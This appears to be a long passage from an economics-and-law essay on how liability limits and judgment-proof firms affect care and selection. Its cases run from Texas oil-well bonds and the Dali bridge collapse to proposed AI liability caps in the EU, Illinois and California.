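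The oil industry's more favourable explanation is that large companies may be good at drilling new wells, and small ones at running old wells cheaply. In the Resources for the Future podcast interview *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Sarah Armitage says that the general pattern of sales fits both this explanation and companies selling wells to escape liability. Transferred wells are more likely to be producing at all, which would fit with buyers having lower costs, but they don't produce much more in total than similar wells that weren't transferred.

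Lower operating costs are a weaker explanation for the plugging gap, because the gap appears even among wells that no longer produce. It also persists five to ten years after the sale, which makes it less likely that buyers are only waiting to restart idle wells when prices rise. The study compares wells of similar age, depth and past production, but Armitage acknowledges that this doesn't fully isolate the effect of a sale, because firms choose which wells to sell and may know things about them that the data don't show.

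The response to the Texas bond also suggests that escape from liability accounts for a real part of the market for old wells, though lower running costs probably matter too. Small firms transferred an unusual number of leases just as the bond rule began to apply to them. If they had held those leases only because they could run them more cheaply, a modest bond would have given most of them little reason to give them up.

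If so, this market moves dangerous assets to the owners with the fewest assets to lose. This is nearly the reverse of the process Alchian described, in which resources pass to firms that realize profits. A buyer may well be profitable, but partly because its accounts leave out the cost of plugging the old well.

Several states are considering whether to require a larger bond whenever a well changes hands. In the example, a 50,000-dollar bond would remove the whole gain from the sale, so the large company would have no reason to sell. It could still gain by selling to a buyer that could run the well for 15,000 dollars less, as long as the bond cost less than 15,000 dollars to arrange. The bond would therefore block sales that only escape liability, while allowing many that reduce the cost of running the well.

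Armitage points out that small firms often pay more for a bond. If they pay more because they are more likely to go bankrupt, the higher price correctly reflects their risk. If they pay more because the surety can't tell which small firms are sound, a larger bond will also prevent some useful sales.

*Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a study of federally funded plugging in six states, finds that for most wells the work cost more than it was worth, although choosing wells better could reverse that result. Leaving a well unplugged therefore isn't always a loss to society, and the five-point gap doesn't measure wasted value. It does suggest that buyers were avoiding an expense the law had assigned to them.

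### When the guarantor can't pay either

*Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes the largest owner of such wells, Diversified Energy, which had about 68,000 American oil and gas wells, more than the next five producers combined. Around 23,000 of Diversified's wells produced no gas between 2021 and 2023. About a quarter of its wells had come from major producers, and Chevron and EQT both sold it large numbers of ageing ones.

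Macey and colleagues estimate that plugging all of Diversified's wells would cost 3.3 to 3.8 billion dollars, while the company's market value was 1.14 billion. Much of the plugging may be decades away, which would make the burden today smaller than the total suggests, but a firm can evidently be very large and still own too little to meet its obligations. Selection depends on the size of a firm's assets relative to the harm it may have to pay for.

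Regulators may then hesitate to make such a firm pay anything. In 2021, Pennsylvania agreed that Diversified had to plug only 50 abandoned wells a year in the state. At that pace, plugging its Pennsylvania wells would take about 740 years. Macey and colleagues suggest that regulators feared a stricter order would bankrupt the company and leave the state with the wells. They are inferring the regulators' reasons, but the fear would be sensible. Such fear acts as a second limit on the company's liability. The company has a reason to keep marginal wells producing a little gas, because retiring them would trigger cleanup costs it can't pay.

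A surety bond helps only if the surety can pay. Indemnity National underwrites about 70% of the bonds for coal-mine cleanup in West Virginia. As of 2022, it had bonded 472 mines, and only 49 of them produced more than trivial amounts of coal. In 2020, ERP Environmental Fund, a mine operator it had bonded, laid off its workers. State regulators decided not to collect on ERP's bonds because they thought the claim would probably make Indemnity insolvent.

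In this case nobody in the chain had much reason to screen carefully. Better-capitalized insurers had left the market as coal declined. Indemnity's gross premiums grew from 2.9 million dollars in 2013 to 105 million in 2023, and more than half of its bond liability was for mines that hadn't produced coal since 2015. A surety that won't have to pay for a bad mine can insure it cheaply, and the low price keeps the operator in business.

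Macey and colleagues therefore favour full-cost bonds, which set aside enough liquid assets to pay for the entire cleanup. A regulator holding that money wouldn't need to fear the firm's bankruptcy. Such a bond removes the liability limit for plugging wells and cleanup, whose cost is fairly predictable. It would be harder to apply to a harm such as a cyberattack by a company's agents, because nobody knows the size of the harm beforehand.

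### Chemical plants after the *Bestfoods* ruling

Oil drillers' records improved after Texas tightened its rules. In 1998, the US Supreme Court loosened a rule for polluting companies, and their records got worse.

*United States v. Bestfoods* concerned the Superfund law of 1980, which requires the owners or operators of a toxic site to pay to clean it up. Cleanup costs an average of 43 million dollars for sites on the government's priority list. If the subsidiary that ran the site cannot pay, the question is whether its parent company must.

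Before 1998, whether a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. In some federal circuits, a parent could be liable if it was able to control the subsidiary. Others required actual control, such as involvement in day-to-day operations. In the rest, a parent was normally liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests. A parent is now liable only for such abuse or if it operated the polluting facility itself. In circuits that had used the broader tests, the ruling lowered C for the corporate group from the parent's assets to roughly the subsidiary's.

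Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the circuits where parent companies gained protection with plants in those where little had changed. They used emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies. Their main comparison is between plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals, so a company becoming careless everywhere, or a chemical going out of use, wouldn't distort the result.

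In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also did 15% to 17% less pollution control that involved changing production, such as modifying equipment. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, didn't change. Akey and Appel found no meaningful change in output or employment.

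Companies report their own emissions, which is a weakness, though the penalties are for false reports and not for high emissions. The fall in pollution control is also small in absolute terms. If a case is one chemical at one plant in one year, plants took production-related measures in only about 5% of cases, so a 17% fall is less than one percentage point.

The pattern across firms supports the judgment-proof explanation. The increase in pollution came mainly from less-solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter, and from parents that were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. A preliminary paper, *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024), similarly finds that oil and gas companies pollute more intensively as they approach distress.

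Investors seem to have welcomed the protection, since shares of the most exposed parent companies rose about 1% more than expected around the time of the oral arguments. The subsidiaries became more likely to have poor credit scores, but Akey and Appel found no statistically clear increase in the number that went out of business. So, at least over this period, the market didn't visibly remove the plants that polluted more.

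### Whether shareholders should pay

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposes removing the limit for torts, so that shareholders would pay the damages a company can't. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as poisoning a neighbour's water. Each shareholder would owe a share of the unpaid damages in proportion to her holding. If the firm worth 1 million dollars did 10 million of harm, someone who owned 1% of it would lose her 10,000-dollar investment and owe another 90,000.

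They would keep limited liability towards lenders and others who contract with the company. A bank can ask about the company's assets, charge a higher interest rate or refuse to lend, but the neighbour can do none of these.

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability not only reduces spending on safety but also draws too many firms into dangerous industries, because it makes a business attractive to its owner even when the business does more harm than good. Borrowing makes this worse, since secured lenders normally collect before the company's victims do. Texas made an exception for oil and gas, where the state's claim for environmental costs comes first. Owners can also close the company and take out the money. State law commonly lets victims pursue them for three to five years afterwards, but some industrial diseases take decades to appear.

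Companies had already organized themselves to benefit from the limit. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study that found unusually fast growth in the number of small firms in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, and attributed it to a wish to avoid liability. They also mention that after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Shell planned to use independent contractors to carry its crude oil. A company could likewise run its riskiest AI agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

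Even under unlimited liability, a shareholder could lose no more than she owns, and she would have a reason to hide her wealth. Collecting small sums from thousands of shareholders would also be expensive. Hansmann and Kraakman claim only that there "may be no persuasive reasons" to prefer the existing rule of limited liability, and that its defenders should now have to justify it. They thought mandatory insurance was an inferior reform. Later evidence from Texas makes it look better than they expected, at least where a regulator can refuse a licence to anyone without a bond and the sureties are solvent.

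The usual defence of limited liability is that people would invest less in risky but useful businesses if they could lose everything they owned. The draft paper *Limited Liability* (Hou, 2023) adds an argument about benefits to others. Suppose a business earns its owner 2 million dollars a year, gives customers and workers another 3 million in benefits, and causes 2.5 million in expected harm. It does more good than harm overall, but if the owner had to pay for all the harm, he would lose half a million a year and close it. A limit that reduced his expected damages to 1 million would keep it open.

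The owner might then take less care, and if the expected harm rose above 5 million, the business would do more harm than good. So in Hou's model the best rule depends on how much outsiders gain from the business and on how much competition it faces. If other firms can easily serve the same customers, those customers lose little when one firm closes, and a liability limit mainly reduces care. Hou would give protection to natural monopolies but not to industries that new firms can easily enter.

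This matters for the selection argument because exit works best where rivals are ready to take over a failed firm's business, and Hou's defence of limited liability is weakest in those markets.

Hou leaves pollution out of the model because victims often can't tell which company harmed them, so the studies of wells and plants don't test the model directly. But they offer little sign of the extra activity the defence relies on. Akey and Appel found more pollution without more output. In Texas, the bond reduced production by small firms, but larger firms took over most of it. Boomhower adds that the lost production may have cost society more than it was worth.

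## The Dali and the Baltimore bridge: a cap set by statute

Unlike the small Texas drillers, who escaped liability because they owned so little, a shipowner in a US court can sometimes limit its liability however much it owns, under the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851. On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six construction workers died. Six days later, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to $43.67 million.

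The U.S. Code's *General limit of liability*, the current text of the Act, caps an owner's liability at the value of the ship plus its "pending freight", the ship's earnings from the voyage. Courts value the ship as it is after the accident. The cap applies only if the fault lay outside the owner's "privity or knowledge", meaning roughly that the owner neither took part in it nor should have known about it.

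*The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) quotes a court's explanation that Congress wanted to encourage investment in shipping by protecting a "physically remote" owner from the crew's negligence. Most principals cannot watch each step an AI agent takes, just as a nineteenth-century owner could not supervise a ship at sea.

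### A limit that falls as the damage rises

Grace Ocean and Synergy Marine's *Petition for Exoneration from or Limitation of Liability* (2024) gives the figures behind the proposed limit:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the ship before the accident | $90,000,000 |
| Less estimated repairs | −$28,000,000 |
| Less estimated salvage | −$19,500,000 |
| Plus 36 days' hire at $32,500 a day | +$1,170,000 |
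| Proposed limit | $43,670,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the repair and salvage costs were early minimum estimates, and higher final costs would lower the limit. In symbols, if V is the ship's value before the accident, D the cost of repairing and salvaging it, and F the freight, then

C = V − D + F

So each extra dollar of damage to the ship reduces what the people it harmed can recover by a dollar. The dive boat *Conception* burned and sank in 2019, killing 34 people, and its owners claimed that the wreck was worth nothing, according to The Maritime Executive's *Baltimore Boxship's Owner Tries to Limit Liability to $44 Million*. Congress later excluded some small passenger vessels from the Act.

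The formula also favours owners of cheap ships. The owner of a ship worth 10 million dollars risks at most that amount plus freight, though an old ship can bring down a bridge as easily as a new one. The *Dali*'s owner had a hull policy with an insured value of 90 million dollars, but the calculation subtracts the cost of repairs without adding anything the policy might pay towards them.

Claims for injury and death have a separate minimum of 420 dollars per ton. At the *Dali*'s 95,128 gross tons, that is about 40 million dollars, or slightly less because the Act leaves out the crew's quarters when measuring tonnage. This minimum could have raised the total limit to at most about 84 million dollars, but none of the increase would have gone towards the bridge.

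In November 2025, the Maryland Transportation Authority (2025) estimated that a new bridge would cost 4.3 to 5.2 billion dollars. State officials were still defending the upper figure the following June, according to States Newsroom's *Transportation officials hold firm on $5.2 billion price tag* (2026). At that price, the proposed limit would have left others to bear 99.2% of the cost. The 5.2 billion figure overstates what the ship destroyed, because the new bridge will have a longer main span and better-protected piers than the old one, which opened in 1977. At officials' first estimate of 1.7 billion, based on the old design, others would still have borne 97.4%.

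Maryland wouldn't have received the whole $43.67 million either, because the court divides the money among claimants in proportion to their proven losses. If the other claims had been $5.2 billion for the bridge and $103 million for the federal government's response costs, the owner of $100,000 worth of ruined cargo would have received about $820.

### When an owner loses the limit

Claimants must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident. The owner must then prove that it lacked privity or knowledge of that cause. Courts usually let an owner keep the limit after a navigation mistake by a competent crew, but not if the owner hired an incompetent crew or missed a defect that reasonable diligence would have revealed.

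The Congressional Research Service describes one case in which a shipowner kept its liability limit and another in which the owner lost it. The owner of a fishing vessel kept its limit after a captain with a spotless record failed to keep a proper lookout and hit an oil platform, even though the owner had no rules on when to use the radar's collision alarm. Hercules Carriers lost its limit after its ship destroyed 1,200 feet of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and killed 35 people. Some of the crew held invalid licences, and the owner had an unwritten policy of disobeying certain maritime regulations.

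This exception exposes an owner to full liability for its own decisions, such as whom to hire and what to repair. The test is loose, as the missing radar rules show. But an owner can't protect itself by avoiding bad news, because its knowledge can be "actual or constructive", according to the New York State Bar Association's *What Does the Titanic Have To Do With the Francis Scott Key*. Constructive knowledge includes faults the owner would have found with reasonable diligence.

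Even a small chance of losing the limit matters when the harm is large. If an accident does harm H and the owner has a probability q of losing the limit, its expected payment is

qH + (1 − q)C

If the harm is $5 billion, the limit is $43.67 million and there is a one-in-ten chance of losing the limit, the expected payment is about $539 million, more than 12 times the limit.

Grace Ocean and Synergy's chance was probably much worse than that. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the first blackout to a single loose signal wire and concluded that the disaster was entirely preventable, according to MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge*. The board also faulted the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, and the poor protection around the bridge.

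In May 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against Synergy, a related company and the technical superintendent responsible for the ship from shore. gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case* reports the allegation that the companies knowingly relied on a pump that didn't restart automatically after a blackout, and that this contributed to a second loss of power. If this is true, people who supervised the ship's equipment knew about the hazard before it sailed.

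Synergy would have faced a particular difficulty, because a manager can generally claim the limit only if it controls a ship closely enough to count as its owner, as Mondaq's *Without Limits* explains. So the petition asserted that Synergy had "substantial control" of the *Dali*. But the more control Synergy claimed, the harder it would have been to deny knowing about the pump. The judge left the question of Synergy's control for trial.

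### What the companies paid

The trial on the limit was due to begin on 1 June 2026. In April, the companies reached a settlement in principle with Maryland. *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026), from the Maryland Office of the Attorney General, gives the final amount as 2.25 billion dollars, which is more than 51 times the limit the companies had asked for. They had also agreed to pay the federal government 101.98 million of the 103.08 million dollars it claimed, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. The federal payment alone was more than twice the proposed limit.

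After the settlements, the court still had not upheld or rejected the limit, and in June the parties agreed to delay the remaining claims. The next figures compare the proposed limit with the Maryland settlement, though the settlement also covers lost tolls, environmental damage and other losses.

| Cost of replacing the bridge | Limit as a share of cost | Settlement as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|
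| $1.7 billion | 2.6% | 132% |
| $4.3 billion | 1.0% | 52% |
| $5.2 billion | 0.8% | 43% |

The settlement gives a rough idea of how the companies saw their chances. If Maryland could have proved 5.2 billion dollars of damage, the 2.25 billion dollar settlement matches their expected payment at a 43% chance of losing the liability limit. If it could have proved only 3 billion, perhaps because the bridge was 47 years old, the same payment implies a chance of about 75%. Both figures are guesses, because the companies may also have paid extra to avoid a public trial while prosecutors were investigating.

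If rebuilding the bridge costs 5.2 billion dollars and the whole record settlement goes towards it, others would still have to pay 2.95 billion dollars. Maryland expects the federal government to reimburse it in full for the rebuilding, so federal taxpayers would pay most of that.

The companies have tried to pass some of their loss to Hyundai. A federal judge in Philadelphia dismissed their suit in August 2026, and in October they asked an appeals court to revive it (Chiem, 2026, *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*). If they succeed, the shipbuilder will have more reason to improve its designs, much as a vendor would if it had to refund purchases made by a faulty shopping agent.

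A different limit did hold on 25 August 2026, when the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic losses. He relied on *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision under which people generally can't recover such losses from a negligent shipowner unless the accident damaged their own property. The failed claims included those of dockworkers who lost work and a shipping company whose vessels couldn't reach their berth, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. Baltimore can still sue over a damaged water main, but not over lost tax revenue.

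For those claimants, C is zero. The *Robins* rule bars this kind of loss whether or not the owner knew of the negligence, so in this respect it is stricter than the 1851 Act. According to The Daily Record's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026), the judge said the rule guards against "boundless, indirect damage claims". Simpson's *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (2026) notes that the ruling ended relatively few cases, because the parties had settled or dropped most of the original 54 claims. But many people with purely economic losses presumably never sued because they knew the rule barred their claims.

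Other shipowners have continued to invoke the Act despite the size of the Maryland settlement. On 13 November 2026, the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* hit a docked cruise vessel in New Orleans, and 36 people went to hospital. A week later, the tanker's owner and manager asked to limit their liability to 24.5 million dollars, according to Biz New Orleans' *Tanker Owners Seek $24.5M Cap in River Collision*. By 23 November, a judge had paused 13 lawsuits. The Act also brings every claim into one court, which helps an owner even if it later loses the limit. UK P&I Club's *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)*, a marine insurer's briefing, lists the single court among the Act's main advantages.

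### Insurers owned by shipowners

Most large shipowners insure their liability to others through protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they insure. Members pay for one another's accidents, and a club may ask them for more money after a bad year. The clubs also share their largest claims with one another and buy reinsurance.

One of these clubs, Britannia, guaranteed the $43.67 million that the *Dali* companies offered the court. The Maritime Executive reports that the companies and their insurers jointly settled the main claims, so insurers probably paid much of the $2.25 billion too.

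Sharing a loss this widely makes it much less likely to drive careless shipowners out of business. If the Maryland settlement were split equally across 10,000 ships, their owners would pay $225,000 per ship, compared with $4,367 under the proposed limit. Few owners would close over either sum, and careful owners would pay as much as careless ones.

Selection then depends on whether the clubs treat careless owners differently. A club can inspect a ship, insist on repairs, charge more to an owner with a bad record or refuse to renew the owner's cover. Refusal is serious because ports, lenders and charterers (the firms that hire ships) commonly want proof of insurance. Members also have reason to support strict standards, since they pay for one another's accidents. A club can therefore screen owners much as a surety screens oil drillers.

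But a liability limit weakens a club's reason to screen, just as it weakens a small firm's reason to take care. Suppose a 50,000-dollar yearly inspection cuts a ship's chance of causing a 5-billion-dollar disaster from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, which prevents an average of 500,000 dollars of harm a year. A club sure of the 43.67-million-dollar limit would save only 4,367 dollars a year and wouldn't require the inspection. If it expected a one-in-ten chance that the limit wouldn't apply, it would save about 54,000 dollars a year, slightly more than the inspection costs.

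In this example, whether the insurer screens at all depends on the fault exception. The insurer charges the owner only for the part of the harm it expects to pay for. A defender of the Act, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warns that repeal would "cause a substantial increase" in premiums because insurers assume that owners can limit their liability. If so, today's premiums leave out part of the harm that ships are expected to do, and the people harmed are in effect subsidizing shipping. The same commentator argues that repeal would put American owners at a disadvantage because most shipping nations have a similar limit. But foreign owners can use the US Act too, as Grace Ocean did.

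The owner faces some financial pressure that doesn't depend on claims by outsiders. Repairing and salvaging the *Dali* would cost at least 47.5 million dollars by the petition's estimate, more than the limit on the companies' total liability to others. Hull insurance may cover much of this, but an owner also loses charter income while its ship is out of service and may pay higher premiums afterwards.

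The civil limit also does not apply to criminal charges. In October 2026, CBS News' *Dali chief engineer blocked from returning to U.S. after trip to India* reported that the engineer faced a charge of failing to tell the Coast Guard about hazardous conditions, though he could avoid a conviction by meeting the terms of an agreement with prosecutors. The indictment announced in May named the manager and its superintendent but not Grace Ocean. Those charges give Grace Ocean a reason to look for another manager, but less reason to change how it chooses one.

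## Liability limits written for AI

Lawmakers are now deciding whether to limit liability for AI, as Congress did for shipowners in 1851. The European Parliament proposed a limit in 2020, but the EU has since passed a product-liability law that forbids such limits. In Illinois, a 2026 bill would have excused AI developers from paying for some of the largest harms.

### The European Parliament's 2020 proposal

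In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a law on harm done by AI. Parliament attached a draft covering "operators", who have some control over an AI system's risks. A firm that deploys an agent for its own benefit would normally be an operator.

Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have needed to prove carelessness, and operators would have had to carry insurance. But Article 5 would have limited compensation to 2 million euros for death or injury, and to 1 million euros for property damage and certain economic losses.

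Suppose one operation of a high-risk system injures 20 people, who lose 1 million euros each, and destroys 10 million euros' worth of property. Article 5 applies its limits to all the victims together and reduces each payment in proportion. The operator would pay 2 million for the injuries and 1 million for the property. Each injured person would get 100,000 euros, and the victims would bear 27 million of the 30 million euros of harm.

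An explanatory recital in the draft suggests that the limits apply to each victim separately, which would allow a much higher total. The recital's reason for the low ceiling is that the regulation concerns harm to "a single person". On that reading, if ten owners each lost property worth 1 million euros, the operator would owe the full 10 million. A court would probably follow Article 5 rather than the recital, because the article's rule for reducing payments makes little sense if each victim has a separate limit.

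Victims might still have gained from the proposal. If they had a 10% chance of proving negligence, an unlimited claim for 30 million euros would be worth 3 million on average, the same as the capped payment. They would therefore gain on a claim of that size only if their chance was below 10%. The ceiling would have applied only to AI systems classed as high-risk. For other systems, the draft kept liability based on fault and left the amounts to national law.

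The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but it did not become law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove but included neither strict liability nor these caps. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Unlimited liability, if the firm can pay

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit what a manufacturer or other liable business owes the injured person.

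The previous law (Council of the European Communities, 1985) let a member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. According to the European Commission, the cap had to be at least 70 million euros. Such a cap could matter a good deal for AI because one faulty model may serve many customers. If a defect injured 1,000 people at a cost of 200,000 euros each, a 70-million-euro cap would leave the victims with 130 million euros of the losses.

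The new directive still does not cover many losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data and damaged property. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for professional purposes. A company such as Hugging Face would therefore have no claim under the directive, although national law might give it one. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. AI developers may often try to use this defence, since their models' behaviour can surprise them.

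Nor does the directive require manufacturers to carry insurance. This matters for judgment-proof firms, whose victims might have done better with Parliament's lower limit. The next figures show what victims would receive for the same 30 million euros of harm if the responsible firm were liable:

| Firm's assets | Liability capped at €3 million, with insurance | Unlimited liability, no insurance |
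|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | €3 million | €500,000 |
| €1 billion | €3 million | €30 million |

Unlimited liability can internalize less of a loss than capped liability backed by an insurer. A statutory cap mainly benefits firms that could have paid more than the cap. If the liable firm is insolvent, the directive allows but doesn't require member states to use compensation schemes.

### Illinois: no liability above a billion dollars

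Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs.

The bill's protection covered "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least 1 billion dollars of property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing, even if it had been negligent, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

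Take a negligent developer whose model commits such a crime and destroys property, without killing or injuring 100 people. If H is the property damage and ordinary law would make the developer liable for all of it, then under the bill

developer pays = H, if H is below $1 billion

developer pays = 0, if H is $1 billion or more

Under the bill, the developer would have paid in full for damage of $900 million but nothing for damage of $1.1 billion. It would have paid $1 billion of that $1.1 billion under an ordinary liability limit of $1 billion. The bill would therefore have removed liability where the harm to outsiders was greatest. It was also more lenient toward careless management than the 1851 Act, under which an owner can lose its liability limit for a fault it should have discovered.

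To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of tests, risk thresholds and precautions, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. These conditions arguably gave developers a strong reason to keep their safety promises, but developers could most easily do so by promising little. A developer was also exempt from the publication conditions if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

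The protection did not cover other firms that deployed the model. Victims with a legal claim could still sue those firms, but few of the firms could pay a billion dollars.

OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then returned the bill to its Assignments committee on 22 May. The bill had gone no further by mid-June.

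### California: an audit as evidence

California's Senate Bill 813 also offered developers protection at first. In its 2025 form, private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general would certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems would get a defence against some civil claims. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The successive texts of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) include a presumption that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise.

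The legislature dropped the presumption from SB 813 before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability limit, defence or presumption. Developers don't have to commission an audit, but if someone sues over harm done by AI, an audit that meets the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

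Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the meaning of this phrase is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could presumably also hurt the developer, for instance if it found a fault that the developer then didn't fix.

Even a favourable audit would leave much of the developer's liability in place. Suppose a victim has a 50% chance of winning 10 million dollars, which makes the developer's expected liability 5 million. If the audit lowers that chance to 40%, the expected liability falls to 4 million, whereas a complete defence would reduce it to zero.

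### Vendors that cap damages at the fees paid

A vendor can limit its liability to customers by contract, without a statute. Software contracts commonly cap that liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a firm pays $24,000 a year for a purchasing agent, which then spends $500,000 on goods the firm can't use or return. Under such a clause, the vendor owes at most $24,000, and the firm loses at least $476,000.

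However, the firm can read the clause before it signs. It can bargain for a higher limit, buy insurance or choose another vendor. It can also set a budget cap. With a budget of 50,000 dollars, the agent could waste no more than that, and if the vendor paid its 24,000, the firm would lose 26,000. Writing X for the loss without any cap, B for the budget and C for the vendor's limit,

customer's loss = min(X, B) − min(X, B, C)

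if the vendor is liable for the mistake.

An informed customer can also give the vendor a reason to improve the agent. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of making the 500,000-dollar mistake, and the vendor could remove the fault for 1,000 dollars per customer. The repair would reduce the damages the vendor expects to pay by only 240 dollars. But a customer without a budget cap would pay up to 4,760 dollars more for the repaired agent, so both sides could gain from the repair.

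This works only if the customer can tell that the repaired agent is better. A household that accepts standard terms for a cheap subscription is unlikely to investigate and can't negotiate much, though it may still be able to limit the agent's budget.

The new EU directive allows some bargaining of this kind between businesses. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to recover damages from that company if the software is defective. The agreement determines which business bears the loss, but the injured person can still claim the full amount.

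### Strangers can't change their terms

Like Hansmann and Kraakman, Bebchuk and Fried (1996) distinguish lenders, who can adjust their terms to a borrower's risk, from accident victims, who can't. In *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, they add that suppliers owed small sums may not find it worthwhile to adjust their terms.

Suppose a bankrupt firm has 1 million dollars and owes 1 million to a bank and 1 million to accident victims. If the bank and the victims shared the money equally, each side would get 500,000 dollars. If the bank has a secured claim on all the firm's assets, it takes the whole million. It can therefore lend to the firm more cheaply, but part of that saving comes from the victims, who never agreed to the loan. Bebchuk and Fried proposed giving secured lenders only partial priority over creditors like these victims.

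A liability limit can have much the same effect. If the Illinois bill had passed, insurers could have charged a protected developer less because it would no longer owe anything for some of its worst accidents. The people at risk from those accidents couldn't have asked for anything in return.

A vendor's contract with its customer normally doesn't bind a third party, who may be able to sue either of them. If a third party recovers $500,000 from the customer in the earlier example, the clause limits what the customer can recover from the vendor to $24,000. The customer, who deployed the agent and can replace it, then bears most of the loss. But if the customer can't pay, the third party needs a claim against the vendor to be compensated.

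In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose companies that humans would own but AI agents would run. Each company could hold property, make contracts and pay damages. Arbel and colleagues expect badly governed companies to squander their money and computing power and disappear, and the survivors to tend to pursue coherent goals. This is close to the selection argument, with the AI-run company in place of the deploying firm.

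A judgment-proof company would face less of this pressure, since harm to strangers couldn't cost it more than it owned. Arbel and colleagues would also let the law hold human owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That would give owners a reason to supervise, at least if they had assets of their own.

### Cheap agents and expensive checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that agents are becoming much cheaper to run, while checking their work still takes scarce human time. A firm can then profit by using unchecked agents, keeping the gains and leaving others with much of the risk. The paper calls the resulting cost to outsiders a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output looks useful while the harm remains hidden.

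A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how a liability limit would make this worse. Suppose a task costs 10 dollars to run and 4 dollars to check. Without a check, it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing 100,000 dollars of harm to strangers, or 10 dollars on average. Assume that checking always prevents the harm. A fully liable firm would check, but a firm whose liability stopped at 30,000 dollars would expect to pay only 3 dollars per unchecked task and would skip the check. These are the firm's expected costs per task, first at that running cost and then after it has fallen to ten cents:

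| Running cost | With a check | No check, full liability | No check, $30,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $14.00 | $20.00 | $13.00 |
| $0.10 | $4.10 | $10.10 | $3.10 |

With the limit, skipping the check saves a firm 1 dollar whether the agent is expensive or cheap to run. That dollar is 7% of the careful firm's cost when the agent is expensive and 24% when it is cheap. If prices follow costs, careless firms can undercut careful ones by a larger percentage as agents get cheaper. Firms would probably also run many more tasks at the lower price, and do more total harm.

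Checking with a second AI would cut the 4-dollar cost, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. They favour liability rules that make firms bear rare, very large losses. They also expect some companies to compete by guaranteeing their agents' results. Such a vendor would have to give up some of the protection of a fee-based damages cap, and customers could treat its guarantee as a sign of quality.

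### The case for limits

The European Parliament gave several reasons to worry about unlimited liability for AI. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, which makes the risk hard to price, and expensive cover could keep small firms from developing new products. Liability can also affect whether these firms can raise capital.

A limit does make insurance easier to sell, because an insurer that misjudges the chance of an accident loses less. Suppose an insurer puts the yearly chance of the earlier 30-million-euro accident between 0.1% and 1%. Without a limit, it would expect claims of 30,000 to 300,000 euros a year. With a 3-million-euro limit and the same uncertainty about the chance of an accident, it would expect 3,000 to 30,000 euros a year.

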